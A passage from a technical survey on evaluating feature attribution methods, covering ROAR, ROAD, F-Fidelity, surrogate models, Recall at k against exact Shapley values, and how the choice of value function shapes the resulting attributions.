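The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information that the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If a single colour fills all the removed pixels, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

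To see how much information masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted such a clue. They altered 70% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images in two ways. The first version removed a circle in the centre, and the second removed the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. Retrained networks reached about 60% accuracy on the first version and 88% on the second, although both had lost the central object.

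Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to recognise. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones. If some neighbours were also removed, it solves for all the unknown pixels at once. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

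They ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured how far the rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Single-colour baseline | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
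| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD leaves out retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the neighbour average was used. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. However, the correlations show that the tests agree more, not that they are more accurate. Averaging neighbours can also leave evidence in the image, as blurring does.

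ROAR and ROAD may share a preference for smooth attributions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image in a dataset of birds. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with random pixels removed and 28% with a single random rectangle removed. By ROAR's standard the rectangle was a far better explanation, although neither choice used the model.

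They then blurred the attributions of several methods before running the tests. Blurring lowered the accuracy, which counts as a better result, in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own attributions improved their ROAR result to the level of the best methods.

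Song and colleagues point out that blurring an attribution can't add information about the model, because it uses only the attribution. An improvement from blurring can still be real, because averaging nearby scores in a noisy attribution can make the information it already contains easier to use. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, since they contained no information about the model.

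### Keeping features instead of removing them

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for ROAR's surprising results, based on negative attribution scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with strongly negative scores stay in the image, even though they may be very informative.

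Suppose kites and hawks have a similar wing shape, which the model treats as evidence for "hawk". The wings get a high score in pictures of hawks, so ROAR removes them, but they get a negative score in pictures of kites and remain. Wings then appear only in pictures of kites, so the retrained network can use them to recognise kites with certainty.

A feature can get a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Suppose the logits for "kite", the correct class, and "hawk" are equal, and a feature then adds 1 to the kite logit and 2 to the hawk logit. The probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to 0.27. An attribution of the kite logit gives the feature a positive score, while an attribution of the kite probability gives it a negative one.

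This would help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR. Their scores are never negative, so ROAR first removes strong evidence, whichever class it supports. Cai and colleagues argue that Hooker and colleagues made ROAR look more discriminating by comparing signed attributions with unsigned ones.

They propose keeping the top features instead. To save time and stay closer to the original model, one version retrains only the last layer, on 10% of the training images. Cai and colleagues estimate that this is 100 times faster than full retraining. The extended version of the paper reports accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 90% of each image removed.

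| Ranking | ROAR (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep and retrain the last layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34% | 63.34% | 19.12% |
| Gradient | 74.05% | 72.58% | 19.81% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.16% | 83.45% | 23.89% |
| Integrated gradients | 79.54% | 83.86% | 31.57% |

With full retraining, the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels were nearly as useful as the highest-ranked 10%. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked pixels were slightly more useful. Retraining only the last layer separated integrated gradients from the other methods much more clearly. Integrated gradients also came first on the two other small datasets.

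Cai and colleagues count this as support for their tests because they expect integrated gradients, for theoretical reasons, to do best. This reasoning is partly circular, since a test of attribution methods should be able to contradict such expectations. Keeping features doesn't prevent masks from revealing the label either, although a network that can change only its last layer can learn less from the masks' shapes.

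They also tried removing features by the absolute value of their scores and retraining the last layer. On ImageNet, they combined this with the keeping test by measuring the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on a ResNet50 but 3.31 on a Swin transformer. Adding noise along the method's integration path raised the transformer score to 30.05.

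The score may be low because opposite effects cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output. The Shapley values are also zero, because each feature adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. An attribution can therefore divide the total change in output correctly and still miss features that matter.

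### Models trained on random masks

ROAR's masks can reveal the label because they depend on the attribution. Random masks avoid this, and a single network trained on them can test every attribution method. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) used this approach in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* for transformers that divide an image into 196 patches and can ignore any of them.

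They fine-tuned a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate, on images with a random number of patches missing. They trained it to reproduce the original classifier's prediction for the complete image. The best possible surrogate would output the average of the original's predictions over all images that contain the visible patches.

Before fine-tuning, most ways of removing patches changed the predictions only slightly when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing, but the changes grew as more were removed. After fine-tuning, replacing patches with zeros worked about as well as ignoring them. Training on masked inputs can therefore also make the choice of baseline matter less.

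The surrogate measures which parts of the image predict the original model's output, and these can differ from the parts the model uses. In the table with two identical columns, the original model ignores the second column, but a surrogate given only that column can reproduce the original's output exactly. Shapley values based on the surrogate therefore divide the credit equally between the columns, while those based on a fixed baseline give all of it to the first.

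A separate evaluator, such as EVAL-X (Jethani and colleagues, 2021), is even less closely tied to the original model because it learns to predict the true labels from randomly masked inputs. If the original model relies on a misleading clue, the evaluator may learn to ignore that clue and give a low score to an attribution that correctly highlights it.

Covert and colleagues compared these approaches on ten ImageNet classes, using their own attribution method, ViT Shapley, and several others. ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest with both the surrogate and a separate evaluator, though it had an advantage in the surrogate test because it had learned its Shapley values from the same surrogate. With ROAR-style retraining, several methods beat it, probably because the retrained network could use the positions of the missing patches. When they retrained the network without information about patch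 positions, ViT Shapley again did best for small numbers of removed patches.

*F-Fidelity*, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a certain share of features removed at random, and never removes more than that share in the test. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and the limit is 10%, F-Fidelity tests an attribution's top 400 pixels by removing at most 100 of them, chosen at random, and averaging the result over many such choices.

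To check whether F-Fidelity worked, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution. More noise should make the explanation worse, so they knew the correct ranking. They compared F-Fidelity with ROAR, with a plain test that removes all the top features, and with R-Fidelity, an earlier test that removes a random part of the top features without fine-tuning. In the table, 1 means that a test found the correct ranking and −1 means that it found the reverse.

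| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR and plain removal both ranked the noisier versions of Grad-CAM above the cleaner ones. When unimportant features were removed instead of important ones, all four tests gave the correct ranking in all three cases. Much of F-Fidelity's advantage over R-Fidelity on images therefore came from one case, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity's own ranking was still imperfect. Adding noise creates large differences in quality, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether F-Fidelity can distinguish two good methods.

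The limit on removal is a problem when features are redundant. If 400 pixels show the same object, removing 100 of them may barely change the prediction, even though the model depends on the object. F-Fidelity also trains its copy on the true labels, so the copy may differ more from the original model than a surrogate trained on the original's predictions would.

The tests therefore measure different networks:

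| Test | Network that receives the altered inputs | Training goal on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC, insertion AUC, ROAD | The original | None |
| ROAR | A new network for each attribution method | True labels |
| Keep and retrain the last layer | The original with a new last layer | True labels |
| Surrogate | A fine-tuned copy | The original's predictions |
| Separate evaluator | A new network | True labels |
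| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | True labels |

### The case for testing the original model

Unnatural inputs are less of a problem if the question is how one particular model responds when features are removed. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, notes that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR, which retrains a series of models, is more informative about which features matter in the dataset. Faithfulness concerns the particular model. Sometimes the unnatural input is also the one that matters in practice. If a broken sensor always reports zero, its operator needs to know how the existing model responds to a zero, not how a retrained model would.

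The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining can also support this view. Each example had 16 features. All contained the same strong noise in different amounts, and four also contained a weak signal that determined the label. They deliberately ranked the 12 features without the signal above the four with it. Removing features in this order quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model, but a retrained model lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made the worst possible ranking look good.

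But a linear model can use features that carry no signal to cancel the noise in the others. Suppose one feature is the signal plus the noise, another is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, the features are −2 and −3, and the model outputs 1. Replacing the noise feature with zero changes the output to −2, which reverses the decision. The model depends on the noise feature even though that feature alone can't predict the label. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model doesn't need the other 12 features because it can cancel the noise using the four signal features alone. The ranking was wrong about the data, but the fall in the original model's accuracy correctly showed that the model used the other 12 features.

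The argument for testing the original model is strongest when the attribution and the test use the same value function. Shapley values with a zero baseline describe how the model responds to zeros, so it makes sense to test them with zeros, however unnatural the inputs are. The argument is weaker when people read a heat map as showing which parts of a photograph led to the prediction. A black patch can lower the score by adding misleading evidence, in which case the drop is poor evidence about the importance of what the patch covered.

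How much this matters depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues found that plain removal ranked attributions about as well as F-Fidelity for text classifiers, which were robust to missing words. They suggest randomly masking increasing shares of a model's input and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, they recommend the simpler test on the original model. If it falls sharply, as it often does for images and time series, they recommend F-Fidelity.

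## Recall at k against exact Shapley values

Recall at k compares an attribution with Shapley values instead of testing it directly on the model, but unnatural inputs are still a problem. Shapley values depend on the model's score for many coalitions, so the baseline and any erratic responses to altered inputs affect the reference attribution.

Let A be the k features with the highest scores in the attribution, and R the k features with the highest Shapley values. Then

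Recall at k = |A ∩ R| / k

If k is 5 and the two sets share four features, the score is 0.8. The order of features within the top k doesn't affect the score, nor does the order of the rest.

The name comes from information retrieval, where recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Here the features in R correspond to the relevant documents, and the attribution's top k features correspond to the documents found. Both sets have k members, so the two shares have the same denominator and Recall at k equals Precision at k. Studies use either name. The two differ only if the sets have different sizes, for example when looking for the reference's top 5 in an attribution's top 10.

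Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. With a recall of r, the two sets share rk features and together contain 2k − rk distinct features, so the Jaccard index is r/(2 − r). A recall of 0.8 becomes 0.67, and 0.5 becomes 0.33. This conversion works for one input but not for an average over many. If recall is 1 on one input and 0 on another, both measures average 0.5, but converting the average recall would give 0.33.

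A random ranking of n features has an expected Recall at k of k/n, because each of the reference's top k features has probability k/n of being in the random ranking's top k. If k is more than half of n, the two sets must overlap, so recall can't fall below (2k − n)/k. With eight features, a random ranking's Recall at 5 averages 0.625 and is never below 0.4. With 50 features, it averages 0.1, so a score of 0.8 is much more impressive with 50 features than with eight.

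### Signs and ties

Shapley values can be negative, so "top k" has two meanings. Suppose three features have Shapley values of 3, −2.5 and 1. The top two are features 1 and 3 by signed value, but 1 and 2 by magnitude. An attribution with exactly the right values would get a Recall at 2 of 0.5 if the evaluator ranked the attribution by one method and the reference values by the other.

Whether to rank features by signed value or by magnitude depends on what the explanation is for. A lender that has to give reasons for a denial needs signed values, because they show which features pushed towards denial. Someone looking for everything that strongly influenced a prediction needs magnitudes. Methods such as SmoothGrad-Squared, whose scores are never negative, can only be compared fairly by magnitude. If fewer than k features have positive Shapley values, a signed top k will also include features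 that had no effect or opposed the prediction.

Ties can also make a perfect attribution look wrong. In an example from *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (Deutch, Frost and colleagues, 2021), the features are eight flights in a database, and the score is 1 if the flights present allow a trip from the United States to France with at most one connection. The direct flight has a Shapley value of 0.41. Four flights to or from London have 0.11 each, two flights to or from Munich have 0.08 each, and the last flight, which is on no valid route, has zero.

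For k = 2, four flights tie for second place. If the reference lists one of them and the attribution lists another, recall is 0.5, although both choices are equally good. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) solves this by accepting every set of k features with the highest possible total Shapley value. Its "ratio precision" is the attribution's largest overlap with any of these sets. Without ties, it equals Recall at k.

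### Recall in the three-feature example

In the three-feature example, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the reference order is 1, 2, 3. The table gives the recall of every possible order.

| Order | Recall at 1 | Recall at 2 | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
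| **Average** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The averages are k/n, as expected. The order 1, 3, 2 has the best insertion AUC and a perfect Recall at 1, but its Recall at 2 is only 0.5, the lowest possible with three features.

A small error can cause this drop. An attribution of 2.25, 1.12 and 1.13 is wrong by only 0.13 on two features, but it puts feature 3 ahead of feature 2 and halves the score. An attribution of 5, 4.9 and −3 is far less accurate but gets a perfect score at every k.

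Kolpaczki and colleagues discuss two alternatives to counting the overlap. Binary precision is stricter and gives a score of 1 if the top k is correct and 0 otherwise. The inclusion–exclusion error is more gradual and measures how serious the mistakes are. It is the smallest ε for which every chosen feature has a Shapley value of at least φ* − ε and every omitted feature has a Shapley value of at most φ* + ε, where φ* is the k-th highest Shapley value.

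For k = 2 in the three-feature example, φ* is 1.25. Choosing features 1 and 3 gives an inclusion–exclusion error of 0.25, because feature 3 falls short of φ* by that amount. Choosing features 2 and 3 gives an error of 1, because the omitted feature 1 exceeds φ* by 1. Recall at 2 is 0.5 in both cases, even though the second choice leaves out the most important feature. However, the inclusion–exclusion error is hard to compare between models because it has the same units as the model score.

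### Where exact values come from

The most general way to get exact Shapley values is to compute the score of every coalition and apply the formula. Each score needs computing only once, because every feature's marginal contributions use the same set of scores. Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions, so there are 65,536 with 16 features, 1,048,576 with 20, and more than a billion with 30.

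The total compute also depends on how much is needed to score one coalition. The largest problem that Kolpaczki and colleagues solved exactly had 20 features, and the score was the accuracy of a random forest trained on only the features in the coalition. Computing the reference values therefore meant training about a million forests. These Shapley values explain a model's overall accuracy rather than a single prediction, but the calculation is the same.

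For decision trees, TreeSHAP finds exact values without going through all the coalitions. With a fixed baseline, a coalition reaches a given leaf of the tree only if it includes certain features and leaves out certain others. Suppose a leaf with output c requires r features to be present and m to be absent. In a random order of arrival, a required feature switches the leaf on if it arrives after the other required features but before all m of the others. Its share of the credit is therefore

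c × (r − 1)! m! / (r + m)!

A feature that must be absent switches the leaf off if it arrives after all r required features and before the rest of the m, so it gets

−c × r! (m − 1)! / (r + m)!

For example, if a leaf with output 6 requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent, features 1 and 2 each get a share of 1 and feature 3 gets −2. Shapley values are linear, so adding these shares over all leaves gives the exact Shapley values for the tree, and adding over all trees gives them for a forest. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this leaf-by-leaf calculation to interactions.

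Different versions of TreeSHAP use different value functions. Some replace removed features with values from a baseline, while others average over the tree's branches, weighted by how much training data went down each one. Both give exact Shapley values, but their top k features may differ.

Exact Shapley values are even simpler to compute for some artificial models. If the score is a sum of known pieces, as in the three-feature example, each piece is divided equally among the features it requires, however many features the model has.

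A reference can also contain exact Shapley values for the wrong model. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP method trains tree models on a sample of coalitions to predict their scores, extracts exact values from the trees, and can then estimate a correction for the difference between the trees and the original model. Unless the trees fit perfectly or the correction is complete, the result is still an estimate for the original model. The same would be true of a reference that used TreeSHAP on trees trained to imitate a neural network.

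### When the reference is an estimate

If computing exact Shapley values takes too much compute, a common substitute is to average each feature's marginal contributions over many random feature orders. A study that uses this average as its reference should state that it is an estimate. More samples reduce the error, but whether the top k is correct also depends on how close the k-th and (k+1)-th ranked features are in value.

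In the three-feature example, feature 3 always contributes 1, while feature 2 contributes 2 if it comes before feature 1 and 0.5 if it comes after. Feature 1 always contributes more than feature 3, so the estimated top two are wrong only if feature 2's average falls below 1. With ten random orders, this happens when feature 2 comes before feature 1 in at most three, which has a probability of 17%. A perfect attribution would then get a Recall at 2 of 0.5 because the reference is wrong. With 100 orders, the probability is about 0.04%.

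Kolpaczki and colleagues give a general approximation. For a feature i with a higher Shapley value than feature j, the probability that M independent samples put them in the wrong order is about

Φ(−√M × (φᵢ − φⱼ) / σᵢⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between their sampled contributions. Halving the gap between two features therefore requires four times as many samples for the same reliability. A study with a sampled reference should report the number of samples and how certain it is that the k-th feature belongs in the top k.

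Leaving out inputs for which exact values are unavailable can also bias the result. Deutch and colleagues developed a fast way of ranking database facts and checked its Precision at k against exact Shapley values, but only where the exact computation had succeeded. The exact computation finished within 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of query results on one benchmark and 83.83% on the other, and most of the rest were very hard to compute, typically running out of memory. The precision scores therefore leave out the hard cases, where the fast method matters most.

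### Finding the top features with few model runs

Recall at k suits tests of methods that estimate Shapley values, because the exact values are what these methods are meant to estimate. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark of 100 problems for such tests. Some are about which features influenced a prediction, and others are about which training examples or which models in a group improved accuracy. Each problem has between 8 and 50 features or other "players". For problems with up to 16 players, the benchmark usually stores the score of every subset of players. For larger ones, it uses decision trees or artificial models with known solutions.

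Muschalik and colleagues gave many estimation methods the same numbers of model runs and measured their mean squared error and Precision at 5. No method was best everywhere by either measure. Two groups did best overall:

- **Regression methods**, such as Kernel SHAP, fit a simple model to the scores of sampled coalitions. They were strongest at explaining individual predictions.
- **Stratified methods**, such as SVARM, group coalitions by size and average within each group. They were strongest at valuing training data and choosing members of a group of models.

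The difference makes sense because a model's accuracy tends to rise steadily with the amount of training data, so grouping coalitions by size removes much of the variation. But the output for a single input can jump when a particular feature appears, whatever the coalition's size. Regression methods also became less accurate when interactions among many players dominated. A good Precision at 5 on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another. Scores are also comparable only within a problem, because a random ranking would average 0.625 with 8 players and 0.1 with 50.

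Kolpaczki and colleagues show that a method can be good at finding the top k without being especially accurate about the values. Their method, CMCS, works as follows:

1. Choose a coalition size at random, then a random coalition of that size.
2. Compute the coalition's score.
3. For each feature in the coalition, remove it and record the fall in the score. For each feature outside, add it and record the rise.
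4. Repeat, and average the recorded contributions of each feature.

Each round takes n + 1 model runs and produces one contribution for every feature, all measured against the same coalition. If that coalition makes all contributions unusually large, the estimates rise together and their order may not change. This shared movement reduces σᵢⱼ in the formula for the probability of a wrong order. It doesn't reduce mean squared error, which is calculated from each feature's error separately.

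The experiments support this explanation. CMCS had about the same mean squared error as a standard method that averages over random orders, but a much lower inclusion–exclusion error for the top k. Stratified SVARM and Kernel SHAP were the two best methods by both measures, though in a different order for each, and CMCS was only slightly behind them at finding the top k. All results were averages over 1,000 runs, with exact values as the reference. Since Kolpaczki and colleagues plotted the inclusion–exclusion error and not the overlap, their results don't show how many of the top features each method found.

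Greedy CMCS saves more model runs by concentrating on pairs of features that might be on the wrong side of the top-k boundary, because a feature's exact value no longer matters once it clearly belongs in the top k. With many model runs, it had roughly half the error of plain CMCS.

### Guarantees for the top k

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) had already used this idea in *SHAP@k* to decide when to stop sampling. They wanted to find the main reasons for rejecting a credit application, with a guarantee that the list is nearly right. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature in the list has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true k-th highest value.

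The simplest way to achieve this is to sample until every feature's confidence interval is no wider than ε. SHAP@k instead compares the lowest lower bound in the current top k with the highest upper bound outside it, and stops when that upper bound exceeds the lower bound by no more than ε. SamplingSHAP@k, the version that averages marginal contributions, also takes new samples only for the two features with these bounds. KernelSHAP@k, the regression version, can't do this because it estimates all the features together.

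Kariyappa and colleagues trained neural networks on four credit datasets and explained up to 100 rejections from each, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.000001. The table compares the average number of model runs with the number of coalitions, which is the number of runs needed to compute exact values with their single baseline.

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP | SamplingSHAP@k |
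|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 2,048 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| HELOC | 23 | 8,388,608 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 32,768 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

With KernelSHAP, the new stopping rule alone reduced the number of runs by a factor of 1.2 to 8.0. With SamplingSHAP, the stopping rule and the more selective sampling together reduced it by a factor of 3.3 to 14.2. But on Give Me Some Credit, computing the exact values would have needed fewer runs than any of the sampling methods. In Kolpaczki and colleagues' results for a film-review classifier with 14 features, SamplingSHAP@k used 626,346 runs on average to satisfy a stricter ε of 0.0005. There are only 16,384 coalitions, so the method must have scored many of them repeatedly. With up to about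 15 features, it is worth checking whether exact computation needs fewer runs before using a sampling method.

The guarantee implies a recall of 1 only if the gap between the k-th and next Shapley values is larger than ε. In the three-feature example with k = 2 and ε = 0.3, the list {1, 3} is acceptable because feature 3's Shapley value is only 0.25 below feature 2's, but the list's recall is 0.5.

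The stated probability is also approximate. The confidence intervals assume that the estimates are normally distributed, and this assumption is least reliable for very rare errors, such as the one in a million allowed here. Each interval is also designed for a fixed number of samples, but the algorithm rechecks the intervals after every new sample, so it has many chances to stop too early.

### Documents as features

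Recall at k can also test attributions of a language model's answer to its source documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Each document is a feature, and a coalition is a subset of the documents. Computing exact Shapley values is feasible when there are only a few documents.

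*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from each of two datasets. Each question had ten documents, of which five were relevant, four were on topic but unhelpful, and one was irrelevant. The value function was the log-probability of the original answer given only the documents in the coalition. Computing exact Shapley values required all 1,024 coalitions, while most of the approximations used 32, 64 or 100.

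Most methods had a Precision at 1 above 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a random choice. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite, which both fit a linear model to the scores of sampled coalitions, did best. Their precision fell only slightly as k rose to 5, but a random ranking's score rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over that range, so a high score at k = 5 is less impressive than the same score at k = 1.

Nematov and colleagues then used a different target for each k, the set of k documents whose removal lowered the log-probability most. They found it by trying every set of k documents, and measured how much of it each method's top k contained. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on the Natural Questions dataset. The approximations used 100 coalitions. Leave-one-out removes each document separately.

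| Method | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Recall at k measures how well an attribution approximates Shapley values for a chosen value function, not whether Shapley values are the right target. Exact Shapley values have a recall of 1 by definition, but they missed more than a fifth of the most damaging sets on average. On another model, Llama 8B, ContextCite beat them at k = 2, with 0.82 against 0.79. A method can therefore have lower recall and still do better at another task.

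The earlier variant of the three-feature example, in which features 1 and 2 reinforce each other, shows the same difference. Removing features 1 and 2, the top two by Shapley value, leaves a score of 1, but removing features 1 and 3 leaves only 0.5.

### Two exact answers to the same question

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, also attribute answers to documents, so that publishers can be paid for their contributions. They choose a value function that lets exact Shapley values be computed efficiently. A language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a coalition is found by taking the best score among its documents for each key point, then averaging these scores over all key points.

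The Shapley values for one key point are then easy to compute. Suppose three documents score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three can provide the first 0.2, so they share it equally. Only the last two can provide the next 0.3, so each gets half, and the last document gets the remaining 0.4. The Shapley values are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, which add up to 0.9 apart from rounding. Each document's final value is its average over the key points.

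Patel and colleagues compared these values with a second set of exact Shapley values. For the second set, a language model wrote a new answer from every subset of the documents, and a judge model scored each answer. They used 30 questions from each of three datasets, with six documents per question. Kendall's rank correlation showed strong agreement between the two rankings on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only moderate agreement on MS MARCO. Both sets are exact for their own value functions, so a low recall of one against the other would not mean that either calculation was inaccurate.

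They also measured the overlap with documents that people had marked as relevant. On MuSiQue, the average Jaccard index was 0.76 for MaxShapley and 0.83 for the method that used more tokens. MaxShapley used 6.2% as many tokens. On the other two datasets, MaxShapley had the higher overlap. This test differs from recall against Shapley values because a relevant document may have had little influence on the answer.

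The judge model added noise to the reference that required more computation. In one case, it scored two answers with the same meaning and nearly identical wording at 0.3 and 1.0. It repeated each score in all ten runs, so scoring the same text again would not have revealed the problem. In a Shapley calculation, each coalition can produce a slightly different answer, so a harmless change in wording can look like a document's contribution.

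Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that if an algorithm generates a new answer each time a coalition appears in the formula, the Shapley values may no longer add up to the right total. Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it fixes this. But the stored answers are still one random sample, and another sample could give a different top k. Computing the reference twice with fresh answers would show how much the top k changes. If the two references have a Recall at 3 of only 0.8 against each other, a score of 0.8 for an attribution may be as good as one can expect.

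## Whether Shapley values can serve as ground truth

Recall at k treats exact Shapley values as the correct answer. The argument for this is that, for a given value function, only one attribution satisfies the four axioms, and a computer can calculate it exactly if the problem is small enough. Anyone can then check another attribution against it by arithmetic, without having to judge whether an explanation looks sensible.

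But researchers have to choose a value function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that they define it in so many ways that the uniqueness theorem no longer justifies any particular attribution. The paper restates the axioms as properties of the model. For example, a feature that never affects the model's output must get an attribution of zero, whatever the data look like. Only Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all the restated axioms.

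We can also choose different axioms. One of the axioms requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. We could instead require features to share the credit in proportion to their values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients would then be the only method that satisfies the axioms. For example, with a zero baseline, the model (x₁ + x₂)³ outputs 216 at the input (5, 1). Shapley values divide this into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36.

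### Kinds of value function

Most value functions differ in where the values of removed features come from. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare the following kinds, including two versions of the fixed baseline (zeros and averages).

| Value function | What replaces the removed features |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The same chosen values every time |
| Uniform | Random values from each feature's range, whether common or rare |
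| Marginal, or interventional | Values that occur together in a random row of the data |
| Joint-marginal | A value from a separate random row for each feature |
| Conditional, or observational | Values from rows that match the features still present |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered inputs that get a chosen target output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from rows with a certain model output, such as approvals |

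The choice matters, for example, when a model uses only one of two correlated features. Suppose a lender's model outputs an applicant's income and ignores their rent. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average, follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, so an applicant's expected income given their rent is half that rent. The next table shows explanations of the output for an applicant whose income and rent are both 1.

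| Value function | Neither known | Income known | Rent known | Both known | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The conditional version credits rent, which the model never uses, because knowing the rent raises the expected income from 0 to 0.5. Rent can even rank above income. If the applicant's income is 1 but their rent is 3, the expected income given the rent is 1.5, and the conditional Shapley values are 0.25 for income and 0.75 for rent. An attribution that correctly ranks income first would then have a Recall at 1 of zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional value functions are the same only if the features are independent.

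The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available features. The conditional version still gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

They also found that conditional values are fragile when features are continuous. If a patient shares no exact measurement with any other patient, any single feature identifies that patient's row, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, so the reference has no meaningful top k. Counting nearly equal measurements as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close two measurements must be to match.

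### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the marginal and conditional versions suit different purposes. They illustrate the marginal version with a lender's model that predicts the risk of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

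This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change in the model's output from setting the feature to its average. The example is still a good argument for marginal Shapley values, because an applicant who changes a feature the model ignores will gain nothing.

Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credits genes the model left out, so a biologist deciding which genes to test next would prefer it.

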